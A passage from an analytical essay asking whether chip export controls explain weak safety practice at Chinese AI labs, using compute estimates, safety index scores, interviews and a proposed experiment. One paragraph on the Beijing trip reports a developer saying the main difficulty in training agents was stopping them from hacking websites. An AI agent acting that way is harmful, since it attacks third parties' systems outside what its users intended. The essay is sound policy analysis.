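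These totals can't simply be divided among the labs, because smugglers and overseas compute providers don't publicly identify their customers. Epoch AI estimates smuggled compute at 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, about 208,000 more than Zakaria does. That difference is ten times the size of DeepSeek's entire reported chip fleet.

ByteDance probably has the most compute of any Chinese lab. Its cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, is the biggest unknown in Zakaria's estimate of overseas capacity. According to a Korean news report, DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company, earned 69% of its first-half 2026 revenue from one customer, which Reuters presumes to be ByteDance (황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*, "US to block China's use of AI chips abroad"). ByteDance also raised its 2026 capital spending by at least 25% and gave domestic chips a larger share (Feng,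 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*).

Alibaba has its own data centres and its own chip designer, T-Head. Zakaria estimates that T-Head has sold 470,000 chips, equivalent to about 70,500 H100s, but it isn't clear how many Alibaba uses. Alibaba also has overseas capacity. The Business Times, citing the New York Times, reports that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for it in Johor.

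Tencent's planned spending is the best clue to its chip access. The company had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to The News International's *China's tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026), which cites Reuters. That is 30 times what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

The figure for DeepSeek comes from leaked minutes of a meeting between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, according to the minutes, DeepSeek had compute equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the preceding two months. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), could not verify the posts about the meeting. "H-series" is also vague,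 since Nvidia's H20 has only about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200.

A transcript of the same meeting mentions roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang equated to 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series. The hardware analyst Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds this ratio reasonable for running models. Matching one Nvidia chip takes three to five Huawei chips for that purpose, and eight to ten for training the largest models. At Zakaria's rate of 2.5 H100s per B200, 4,000 B-series chips would be equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. It is unclear whether the 20,000 includes them.

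Zhipu and MiniMax have the most reliable figures, because both had to disclose their spending on research compute before they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports $216 million for Zhipu from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and $141 million for MiniMax in the year to September 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024.

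Dividing by a rental price gives a rough number of chips. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3 an hour, and a year has 8,760 hours, so MiniMax could have rented

$141 million ÷ ($3 × 8,760) ≈ 5,400 chips

all year at the high price, or 10,700 at the low one. Zhipu could have rented 8,200 to 16,400. Neither figure includes the chips that serve customers, and Zhipu's also leaves out hardware that it owns.

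Moonshot discloses neither its chips nor its spending, but its chip use can be roughly estimated from its Kimi K3 model. Cunningham estimates that K3's main training took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, assuming Moonshot used as much text as the Chinese delivery company Meituan did for a similar model. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency, that would have taken 19 million H800 chip-hours. If the run lasted three months, Moonshot would have needed about 9,000 H800s for it, and more for its experiments.

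Even the smallest of these fleets is large compared with what safety testing requires. On 5,400 chips, the oversized network-attack test would take less than three hours. Differences in chip supply should therefore mainly affect filtering.

### Total compute, compute per user and the chip constraint

A lab with many chips can still be short of them if it has many users. The relevant measure for filtering is the capacity a lab has left after serving all its users.

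User numbers are a poor guide to the demand on a lab's chips. Corvino assumes that a casual user generates about 1,000 tokens a day, so a business customer that uses a trillion tokens a year creates as much work as 2.7 million casual users. Zhipu's figures are even harder to compare, because most of its business runs on its customers' own chips.

DeepSeek is the only lab whose spare capacity an outsider can roughly estimate. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and that its 16,000 Huawei chips could handle 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash model. Paying customers would then take up roughly a sixth to nine tenths of the chips' capacity, before counting the free chatbot. At the low end, DeepSeek could easily run even Anthropic's first filter, which added 23.7% to serving compute. At the high end, it would have room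 only for the later version, which added 1%.

Chip counts are usually given in H100 equivalents, which understate how much filtering and safety testing Chinese labs can do. Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20 chips, which Zakaria counts as only 224,000 H100s because they are slower at arithmetic. Yet the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models, which is what filters and most safety tests require.

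A big company's total also includes chips that its AI lab cannot use. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* points out that Google DeepMind can't use much of Google's compute because Google rents it to other firms or uses it for other products. The same must be true of the chips Alibaba rents out through its cloud and those ByteDance uses to choose videos for its apps.

The chip constraint, which leaves out shortages of money, is different again, as two invented labs show.

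| | Platform company | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it has | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| Chips it would buy without export controls | 600,000 | 15,000 |
| Chips it would buy with unlimited money | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| Shortfall due to controls | 300,000 | 5,000 |
| Shortfall due to lack of money | 0 | 85,000 |

The platform company has 30 times as many chips as the startup, but export controls reduced its purchases by more, both in number of chips and as a share of what it would otherwise have bought. If the controls weakened safety practice, they could therefore have weakened it more at the platform company.

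DeepSeek seems to be short of both chips and money. According to the minutes, Liang blamed both restrictions on buying chips and China's lower investment in AI. He reportedly said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding, more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), on compute.

Tencent's abandoned Nvidia budget comes closer to a direct measure of the chip constraint. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reports that all three companies are moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. The difference between the compute Tencent planned to buy and the compute it ends up with would show how much it lost. Beijing would be responsible for some of that loss, though, since Feng reports that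 ByteDance shifted its budget partly because the government called for it.

### Compute beside the safety scores

The compute figures here come from different years and measure different things, so they support only a rough ranking.

| Lab | Basis for the estimate | H100 equivalents | Safety score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Overseas clusters, spending plans | Unknown, probably the most | Not graded |
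| Alibaba | Own data centres and chips, overseas capacity | Unknown, probably far more than the startups | 0.87 |
| Tencent | Planned purchases | Unknown, probably far more than the startups | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | Leaked minutes, 2026 | About 20,000 | 0.47 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Share prospectus, 2024–25 | 8,200 to 16,400, research only | 0.88 |
| Moonshot | Estimated training of Kimi K3 | About 9,000, for one training run | Not graded |
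| MiniMax | Share prospectus, 2024–25 | 5,400 to 10,700, research only | Not graded |

There is no apparent relationship between the labs' access to chips and their safety scores. Alibaba almost certainly has several times as much compute as Zhipu, but their scores differ by only 0.01. DeepSeek scores well below both.

Three labs can establish little about how compute relates to safety. On a scale from −1 (exactly opposite orders) to +1 (identical orders), the rank correlation between the two is −0.5 if DeepSeek has more compute than Zhipu and +0.5 if it has less. Either order is possible because Zhipu's figure is a year older and covers only research.

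The scores are just as unstable. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, Zhipu came first of the three labs and Alibaba last, which makes the correlation −1 or −0.5. Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence, because three labs can finish in only six orders, and chance alone would produce the predicted one a sixth of the time.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and most of DeepSeek's chips reportedly arrived at some point that spring or summer. DeepSeek may therefore have had far fewer than 20,000 chips during the period its score covers.

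### Zhipu and the Entity List

Zhipu has the highest safety score of the three Chinese labs in the Index. The Future of Life Institute calls it more transparent than its Chinese peers and credits it with some infrastructure for responding to incidents. But the United States added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, on top of the general chip rules, so if chip rules weaken safety practice, Zhipu should be among the labs where the effect is clearest.

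Part of that lead may come from answering the institute's survey, which the other two did not do. The listing also didn't stop Zhipu from renting compute, since its $216 million of research spending covers the six months before the listing and the six months after. Comparing the two periods in the prospectus would show whether spending fell. If it kept rising, Zhipu may have lost very few chips because of the listing.

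Zhipu had eight months to write the safety framework it promised in Seoul before the US added it to the Entity List, so its failure to publish one is not clearly better evidence for the chip claim.

American hostility is a more plausible reason for the broken promise. A company that the US government has just blacklisted may see little point in keeping a commitment made at a summit with Western governments. But Zhipu's blacklisting doesn't explain why the other Chinese signatories hadn't kept their commitments either.

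Washington also did not choose Zhipu at random. US officials have alleged that leading Chinese AI firms have military ties, which Zhipu and Alibaba deny. A lab that works closely with the state might disclose less about its models regardless of the chip rules, and an analyst could wrongly attribute that secrecy to the listing. Zhipu's sale of shares in Hong Kong, however, required the company to disclose more about its business.

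### ByteDance, a large buyer without a score

ByteDance would be the most useful Chinese lab to grade. It has money, probably has more compute than any of the others, and keeps most of its leading models closed. Chip shortages, lack of money and open release are therefore poor explanations for weak safety practice there.

The little evidence available does not suggest that ByteDance's safety practice was better than the startups'. Neither ByteDance nor the startups appeared on METR's 2025 list of published safety policies. ByteDance's new safety department may improve its practice.

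We would learn more from a low score for ByteDance than from a high one. If reviewers gave it 0.8, about the same as Alibaba, that would show a Chinese lab can have closed models and plenty of compute and money, yet still do little on safety. If they gave it 2.0, about the same as Google DeepMind, the reason could be its chips, its wealth or its closed business model.

ByteDance may also offer an early test of the November 2026 rule on chips rented abroad, because so much of its compute appears to be in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says that Chinese firms are the dominant customers in that rental market and that the rule's threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. ByteDance could lose a large amount of compute and still have more than Moonshot. If its safety work then shrank, the loss would explain this better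 than a low absolute number of chips.

### xAI, and the search for its opposite

Elon Musk's company xAI shows that plentiful chips don't guarantee good safety practice. Epoch AI lists xAI, under its newer name SpaceXAI, among the five leading developers whose compute it tracks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 as models that used a lot of compute for their capabilities.

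In the July 2026 Index, xAI scored 0.65, below both Zhipu and Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. It also found that xAI's procedures don't tie worrying test results to release decisions, so the danger thresholds in its safety framework don't bind the company in practice. More chips would not fix either problem.

A developer with few chips and strong safety practice in every area is harder to find. Every company that scored above a D- in July was American and had a lot of compute. Mistral, which may be short of compute, came last.

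Individual practices offer better examples than labs' overall records. MiniMax, with perhaps 5,400 to 10,700 research chips, did well in Tech Against Terrorism's tests. DeepSeek published its safety report on R1 before most of its present chips arrived. Neither lab is strong on safety overall, but these cases show that a lab doesn't need as many chips as American labs have to train a model to refuse harmful requests or to disclose unflattering results.

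OpenAI and Anthropic published their first safety frameworks in late 2023, when they had far less compute than they do now. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that did better than most in Cisco's jailbreak test, took 4 × 10^25 operations. That is less than twice Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3. OpenAI still had more resources than K3's developer, since it spent some $5 billion on research compute that year. But the comparison suggests that a training run of K3's size does not prevent a lab from having a framework or building stronger refusals.

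So having plenty of chips is not enough to ensure good practice, and several individual practices don't require a large supply. Chips could still make a real contribution. For example, a lab's safety score might start at 10, rise by 20 if the lab has plenty of chips, and rise by 40 if its managers care about safety.

| | Managers don't care | Managers care |
|---|---|---|
| Few chips | 10 | 50 |
| Plenty of chips | 30 | 70 |

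Chips add 20 points to every lab's score in the table. Comparing only a chip-rich lab with indifferent managers, which scores 30, and a careful lab with few chips, which scores 50, could hide that effect and make chips look useless. Chips may instead help only where managers already want to test. In that case, we could learn nothing from xAI about what a careful Chinese lab would do with more chips.

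### Six labs and twenty groupings

Grading the other four Chinese labs would be of limited help. This would be true even if the three labs rich in compute (ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent) all scored higher than the three with little (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax), which is about as clear a result as six labs could give.

If chips made no difference, any three of the six would be equally likely to come top. The number of possible trios is

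6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20,

and only one of them consists of the three rich labs. The one-sided p-value, meaning the chance of a result at least this favourable to the chip claim if chips don't matter, is therefore 1/20 = 0.05. That just reaches the usual standard for statistical significance, and no result with six labs could do better. An analyst who would have been equally struck by the reverse pattern should double it to 0.10.

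One swap in the ranking is enough to undermine the result. If DeepSeek came third, ahead of the lowest-scoring rich lab, the p-value would be 2/20, or 0.10. Alibaba's and Zhipu's scores differ by only 0.01, so a swap like this could easily reflect how the reviewers scored the labs rather than a real difference between them.

Adding Zhipu to the poor group raises the number of possible groupings to 35 and lowers the best possible p-value to 0.03. A larger sample would help more. In modeling Chinese demand, Corvino assumes five major labs and ten mid-tier ones. With five rich labs among fifteen, there are 3,003 possible groupings, so even an imperfect pattern could be distinguishable from chance. But reviewers would have to grade many more Chinese companies than they do now, including some that publish very little.

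A small p-value would still not show that chips were the cause. Among the nine companies in the July Index, the five whose compute Epoch AI tracks finished first, second, third, fourth and seventh. Only four of the 126 ways to choose five companies out of nine do at least that well, so the one-sided p-value is 0.03. But those five are also the five American companies, so the same calculation would equally support the claim that American law, customers or habits produce better safety practice.

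### What else separates the rich labs from the poor ones

Comparing Chinese labs only with each other removes nationality as an explanation, but it leaves other differences that coincide with access to chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are older companies with large profitable businesses outside AI, while Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek all date from 2019 or later. If the first group all had more compute than the second, dividing the labs by compute would also divide them perfectly by age, and almost perfectly by size and wealth. Statistical adjustment cannot separate the effect of compute from those of age, size and wealth when the same labs have more of all four.

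The bias could run in either direction. Established companies may do more safety work regardless of their chip supply, but they may also have more reason to say little publicly, since the Chinese and US governments both watch them closely.

Labs' reliance on foreign customers does not follow their access to chips. MiniMax sells mostly abroad, where buyers and regulators may ask about safety, while Zhipu courts Chinese state bodies. Political ties further complicate the comparison because the labs are not fully separate. Tencent and a national AI investment fund both invested in DeepSeek's 2026 funding round.

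Zhipu and MiniMax are probably the closest match. Both are startups that went public in the same month, and both disclosed their spending on research compute, with Zhipu spending about 1.5 times as much. If reviewers graded MiniMax too, comparing the two would hold size and wealth roughly constant. However, they have different customers, only Zhipu is on the Entity List, and the difference in their compute is small compared with the gap between either lab and ByteDance.

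Following one lab as its compute changes avoids more of these problems. If the leaked minutes are right, DeepSeek more than doubled its compute within two months in 2026, while its founder and regulator stayed the same. Its safety record afterwards was mixed. The V4.1-Flash report had no safety section, but Concordia AI carried out an outside assessment. DeepSeek also took in $7.4 billion and gained new shareholders at about the same time as it got the chips. Any of those shareholders might have asked for the assessment, and only people inside the company would know whether any did.

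## Evidence from inside the labs

Often only the people who skipped a safety test know why. Comparing labs or years can suggest a reason, but a memo, a chip-booking record or a candid remark can sometimes show it directly. Using such evidence to test a causal claim about a single case is called process tracing. The investigator works out what evidence should exist if each explanation were true, then looks for it.

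### The traces each explanation would leave

Suppose a lab released a model without testing whether the model could attack a computer network. The chip explanation is that the lab would have run the test if it had had more chips.

| If the main reason was | The lab's records would show |
|---|---|
| Too few chips | The safety team asked for chips, didn't get them in time and dropped the test |
| Overstretched engineers | Chips were free, but nobody had time to build the simulated network |
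| Release pressure | The lab planned the test, then cut it when a rival announced a launch |
| Regulatory priorities | Staff finished the required content checks and planned nothing else |
| Little interest in the risk | Nobody proposed the test |

A piece of internal evidence supports an explanation only if it would be unlikely under the rival explanations. An email complaining about the chip shortage is consistent with chip constraints causing weak safety practice, but an engineer could also have written it at a lab where weak practice had another cause.

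Wu and colleagues give an example of a better trace, on a different question. A ByteDance job advert asks applicants to use TensorRT-LLM, software that runs language models on Nvidia chips. The researchers call this a "smoking gun" that ByteDance serves its models on Nvidia chips, since a company without such chips would be unlikely to ask for the skill. The advert doesn't show how many chips ByteDance has.

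Finding no request to run the network test would be more informative than finding one. If a chip shortage stopped the test, somebody at the lab must have wanted to run it. The lack of a request would therefore nearly rule out the chip explanation for that test, unless staff had stopped asking because they knew the answer would be no.

### How far a trace should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Starting from even odds, the probability that chips are the cause, once the trace has turned up, is

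P(trace if chips are the cause) ÷ [P(trace if chips are the cause) + P(trace if they are not)].

The probabilities in this table are invented.

| What the investigator finds | Probability if chips are the cause | Probability if they are not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general complaint about chips | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The same complaint, where nearly every lab complains | 0.95 | 0.9 | 51% |
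| A record of a safety test cancelled for lack of chips | 0.3 | 0.02 | 94% |
| No such record, after a full search | 0.7 | 0.98 | 42% |

A record of a cancelled test is strong evidence that chips are to blame, because such a record would almost never exist otherwise. Even if chips were to blame, the investigator would find one only 30% of the time. Failing to find one lowers belief in the chip explanation only a little, because most labs would have no such record either way.

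The second row is probably closer to reality than the first. Kyle Chan told Scientific American that Chinese labs talk about their limited compute "all the time".

Repeated complaints can also mislead, because people who work in the same industry under the same rules and read the same news are not independent witnesses. Ten independent complaints, each with the odds in the first row, would raise belief to 98%, higher than the cancelled test does. When the complaints are not independent, the tenth may add almost nothing.

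Even when a lab's records say a safety test was cancelled because no chips were available, the explanation needs checking, since it is a convenient one that blames nobody at the lab. An investigator would want to know how the lab was using its chips that week. If nearly all of them were training the next model, the shortage and the lab's priorities both contributed to the cancellation, and the investigator would need to find out whether the lab would have run the test if it had more chips.

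### What executives say about compute

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has complained about chips for years. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said money had never been a problem for the company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to Zhang, the leaked minutes of his 2026 investor meeting record Liang attributing every difference between China and the United States in talent, model capabilities and applications to computing resources.

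At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting delivery requirements used "the vast majority" of his team's compute, while American labs put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. He thought total US compute might be ten to a hundred times larger. His remarks appear in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

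Lin's account supports one step of the chip claim, that a lab short of compute serves customers first and cuts back on other things. It is striking because Alibaba has far more compute than the startups. But Lin was comparing delivery with research in general, and he did not list safety tests among the things Qwen had to give up.

Lin also said that Qwen's researchers could not run every experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, so they tried ideas on one with 1.8 billion. A safety team could develop its tests on a small model the same way, but would still have to run them on the large one to learn what that model can do. Lin mentioned that his team also supplies guardrails to Alibaba Cloud's customers, so at least one kind of safety work gets a share of Qwen's resources when customers want it.

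Service notices are better evidence of a shortage than interviews, because a company that turns customers away loses money. For example, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions after Kimi K3's launch, though this does not show that the company dropped a safety filter or test.

Liang's more detailed answers to investors complicate his complaint. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) contains 13 selected questions and answers, translated from an unofficial recording that Liang has not confirmed. In these answers, he gives different reasons for different weaknesses:

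- Exploratory research needs very few chips. It needs ideas, and many people thinking about the problem.
- High-quality labelled data takes time to build up, and neither money nor chips sets the maximum pace.
- Hallucination, a model's habit of stating falsehoods as fact, could be reduced with better post-training, but people haven't put much effort into it and it isn't a priority.

The last answer is the most relevant. Hallucination is a known fault that makes a model less reliable, though it is not a catastrophic danger. The founder blames compute for DeepSeek's distance from the American leaders, but he attributed hallucination to a lack of effort. If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek can leave a problem unsolved for reasons other than a lack of chips.

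Liang also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. If its researchers have no time to build safety tests, the need for labelled data may be a bigger reason than the work of adapting models to Chinese chips.

None of the 13 questions is about safety. ChinaTalk also noted in its introduction to the 2024 interview that DeepSeek's mission statement does not mention safety. These omissions are weak evidence about whether chips limit safety work. Investors ask about technology and returns, and a founder might leave safety out of such a meeting 90% of the time if a chip shortage were holding safety work back and 95% of the time if it weren't. Under those assumptions, silence lowers the probability of the chip explanation from 50% to 49%. Silence is more informative when someone has asked the speaker directly why a lab does so little testing.

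### An answer from Moonshot

On 26 April 2026, a group of Western writers met three senior Moonshot researchers, Lai Guokun, Du Yulun and Mao Shaoguang, in Beijing. Colville's *Moonshot, Revisited* reports that one of the researchers called testing for catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI "overrated", beyond training models to refuse questions such as how to build a nuclear bomb. He summed up the reason as "We don't have the best model."

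Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, has published two accounts of this conversation, which differ on the role of compute. The earlier one, China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, says the engineers see little need to study the dangers of superintelligence because of Moonshot's compute constraints. In the later one, Colville himself makes the link to compute, and the reason he quotes from the engineer is that other models are better.

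An engineer who says "we have no chips to spare for testing" is making the chip claim, but "our model isn't good enough to need it" describes a different path, in which fewer chips lead to a weaker model that the lab has less reason to test. The first step has some support from an engineer at the same meeting, who thought Moonshot was "unlikely" to catch up with American labs because of its limited compute.

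Through this path, the chip shortage reduces testing partly by making the models less dangerous. Extra chips would first give Moonshot a more dangerous model, and would lead to more tests only if its engineers then changed their minds about testing.

Chinese labs may have begun to add safeguards as their models become more capable, since Kimi's limits on offensive cyber work followed the release of the much stronger K3. But government testers criticised K3's safeguards before the limits were introduced, and Chinese officials were paying more attention to such risks, either of which could also explain the change.

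Colville found the same "deal-with-it-later pragmatism" at every lab on the trip, including those with plenty of compute. This is evidence that a compute shortage did not cause the attitude, but it is weak because the Chinese labs with the most chips also trailed the American leaders, and their staff could have given the same excuse.

The writers also heard about safety work that outsiders would probably have missed. A developer who trained agents at one company said the main difficulty was stopping the agent from hacking websites. The team had built an internal safety framework, drawing partly on work by METR. Colville says that technicians on the trip had been working on such problems for months before Chinese regulators issued guidance on agents. Scarce chips did not prevent the company from doing this work, and it had a commercial reason to do it, because an agent that breaks into websites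 causes problems for anyone trying to sell it.

### Three accounts of one trip

Two other people on that trip wrote about the labs' attitude to safety. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, found that everyone wanted more Nvidia chips and felt limited by the shortage. He also found that far fewer researchers than in the United States had opinions about the long-term social risks of their models. They saw their role as building the best model, and questions about how models ought to behave met with "simple confusion". Lambert attributes this partly to an education system that does not encourage debate about how society should change.

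A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs replied that building superintelligence takes people mature enough to accept responsibility for it. In practice, the reader wrote, an engineering mindset and "power" often overwhelm broader scientific, political and moral views. Nobody has confirmed the commenter's identity, but this person criticized the company's culture when they could have blamed chip constraints.

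Matt White of the Linux Foundation, who was also on the trip, reports in *Eight Days in China* (2026) that most major labs employ safety researchers. He says their work is genuine but centres on content moderation, compliance and preventing misuse. He attributes the difference from Anthropic and OpenAI to institutional priorities, regulation and perhaps a preference for problems that have already appeared.

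Colville, Lambert and White visited many of the same offices together in the same week and discussed the visits with each other, so their agreement that culture and priorities explain more than chips do should count for only a little more than a single account. White also has working relationships with these labs through the PyTorch Foundation, which may encourage a generous reading.

### What speakers stand to gain

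People at the labs have reasons to shade their answers, and the reasons depend on who is listening.

Chinese labs have an incentive to complain about chips to Americans who might influence policy. According to Graylin and colleagues, Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against US designations that they consider unjustified. Linking chip restrictions to safety could help that campaign. A lab that publishes no safety tests would also rather blame the US government than its own managers.

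Liang's account of DeepSeek's constraints changed when he sought investment. In 2024, when DeepSeek had no plans to raise money, he said money was not a problem. In 2026, when he was raising more than 50 billion yuan, he cited China's lower investment as well as chip restrictions, according to the minutes. Both statements may have been true, since DeepSeek's needs had grown. The minutes also record a claim that DeepSeek achieved results comparable to the American leaders' with about a twentieth of their compute, which makes the shortage a selling point. A company seeking investment has an incentive to say it has overcome a shortage and to leave out the work it dropped.

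Descriptions of Huawei's hardware vary in the same way. According to the minutes, Huawei's new 950 SuperPod matches Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. Practitioners Graylin met in Shanghai said Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Part of the difference is that a SuperPod links thousands of weaker chips into one system. But DeepSeek is a Huawei partner and had a state-backed AI fund among its investors, so people at the meeting had reason not to criticise Chinese chips.

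Western writers are also an audience for the labs. According to China Chatbot, an anonymous source who had met Colville's group told The Beijing News that such visits were a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. Colville says Moonshot is on a "charm offensive".

Remarks that make the speaker look bad therefore deserve more weight. An engineer who was trying to charm Western writers and still called safety testing "overrated" probably meant it. Liang had nothing to gain by telling investors that hallucination was not a priority. Both remarks suggest that the labs' priorities contribute to weak safety practice. Comparable evidence for chip constraints would be a lab telling its investors that it had cancelled safety tests because it could not get enough chips, but no such admission is on the public record.

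### Zhipu's and MiniMax's accounts

Hong Kong law makes directors liable for untrue statements in a share prospectus, which gives it an advantage over an interview as evidence. The research compute totals in Zhipu's and MiniMax's prospectuses show that both companies could have paid for safety tests, but they don't show whether anyone asked for them.

In these documents, a company lists every risk it can think of, partly to protect itself if shareholders later sue. A warning that US export controls *could* limit its access to chips would therefore appear whatever the true reason for weak safety practice. The warning is informative if it describes a particular event, such as a lost supplier or a delayed model. Zhipu has more to disclose about export controls than MiniMax because it is on the Entity List.

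Financial accounts can also help distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of money. Suppose a lab budgets $200 million for compute but can find only $150 million worth to rent. The unspent $50 million suggests that chip supply is the limit. If the lab spends all $200 million and then has to borrow, money is the tighter limit. Both companies are now listed and publish regular results, so analysts will be able to look for unspent compute budgets after the November 2026 rule on rented chips.

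The accounts could show an effect on safety only if they listed safety work and staff separately from other research. Otherwise, readers can't tell from a rise in research spending whether a lab hired any safety testers.

### Asking the researchers

The simplest approach would be to ask Chinese safety researchers what holds their work back. The nearest published equivalent is *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, an interview study from March 2026. Participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism that AI could rapidly improve itself. A professor from China described the country's AI companies as "very application oriented" and said they just wanted to make money with AI. This fits the explanation that safety is a low priority at Chinese labs, but the interviews were about beliefs, not obstacles to safety work, and the researchers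 warn that their limited data make international comparisons speculative.

The number of safety papers published gives a rough idea of how tight the chip constraints are. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia AI's database shows Chinese safety papers rising from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. All this growth happened under chip controls. But most of the authors work at universities and can study small models that need little compute. They may still be unable to do the research they most want to do.

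A good survey would first ask researchers at labs and universities to describe the last safety project they dropped or postponed and to say why, without mentioning chips. It would then offer a list of possible reasons, including a lack of compute, engineers, access to models or managers' approval, and fear of publishing.

The survey could also ask each researcher to choose between 100 chips for three months, two experienced engineers, and a promise that the lab would delay a release if a test went badly. Having to choose would show which shortage affects them most, since people can easily say that they need more of everything.

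Experienced staff may be one of the scarcer resources at Chinese labs. Wu and colleagues found that technical job adverts ask for an average of 5.5 years of experience at American labs and 1.6 at Chinese labs. A young team may be excellent at training models and still have nobody who has designed a test for dangerous capabilities. Wu and colleagues' table of hiring areas has rows for coding, companions and robotics but none for safety. They chose those categories themselves, so the 1,604 adverts would have to be searched again to find out whether the labs were hiring for safety.

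### Which records to look for

The most useful records would show decisions as people made them, before anyone had a reason to explain them to outsiders:

- **Compute allocation logs.** These show which team asked for chips, how many it got and how long it waited. If safety teams wait three weeks and product teams two days, the lab is rationing by priority. If everyone waits three weeks, the shortage is general.
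- **Plans for tests that did not happen.** An investigator would need the original plan, the date of the cancellation and the reason written down at the time.
- **Tests that happened late.** A test that finished two weeks after release may have waited for chips, for engineers or for nobody in particular.
- **Staff calendars and task lists.** These would show whether engineers had time to build a test when chips became free.

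The best place to start is a lab whose safety practice varies between releases. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Concordia AI reviewed ten major Chinese companies and found that five had recently published a safety evaluation with a model, though not necessarily with every release. If a company published one with its spring model but not with its autumn model, the investigator can ask what changed, since its managers, regulator and habits were much the same both times. The chip explanation becomes much stronger if the logs show that the safety team requested chips both times and got them only in the spring, and much weaker if the team made no request in the autumn.

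Few outsiders could get such records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reports no known third-party testing of Chinese systems before release, and it is unclear how much outside assessments in China rely on non-public information. Foreign auditors also face legal barriers, language and cultural differences, and governments that may not want a rival country's experts inside a leading lab. A Chinese organisation has a better chance of getting access. A contract like the one between DeepSeek and Concordia AI could cover six months of allocation logs, with model names and total chip numbers removed.

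### A trial with reserved chips

An experiment could answer the question more directly than archival research. A funder would give a lab's safety team chips that nobody else at the lab may use, then observe what the team did with them. Sixty-four chips for 90 days come to about 138,000 chip-hours, or $276,000 at DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip-hour. That is enough computing time to run the oversized network-attack test more than nine times.

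The trial needs something to compare the chips with. One group of safety teams could get the chips, a second could get two engineers, and a third could get nothing. Suppose all three groups ran four tests per quarter before the trial, and during it the teams with no help run six, the teams with chips run seven, and the teams with engineers run eleven. All the teams would have improved by two tests anyway, so the chips added one test and the engineers added five.

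There are too few Chinese labs to fill three groups, so the organisers could give each lab all three kinds of help in turn, in random order. One drawback is that a simulated network the engineers build in one quarter will still be useful in the next.

The organisers would also have to track how many of its own chips the lab gives to safety. If the team had 50 chips and the lab took back 40 when the 64 arrived, the team gained only 24. A lab that did this would show that it wanted to keep safety work about the same size and have someone else fund it. Idle chips would point to a shortage of staff or ideas. If the team used every chip within days and completed tests it had already planned, it had probably lacked compute.

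Labs that agree to such a trial probably care more about safety than those that refuse, so the result would be a poor guide to the rest. The trial's chips are also reserved for safety work, whereas a lab could use chips it bought after the US loosened export controls for anything. A large effect would therefore show that safety teams are short of compute, but not that export controls are the reason or that lifting them would help. Managers can leave a safety team short of compute even at a lab with plenty of chips, as the complaints from OpenAI's testers suggest.

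Running the same trial at an American lab would help with this. If reserved chips led to as many extra tests there as at the Chinese lab, the more likely cause would be how labs divide their compute. A large difference only at the Chinese lab would strengthen the case against the chip rules much more than any executive's complaint has.
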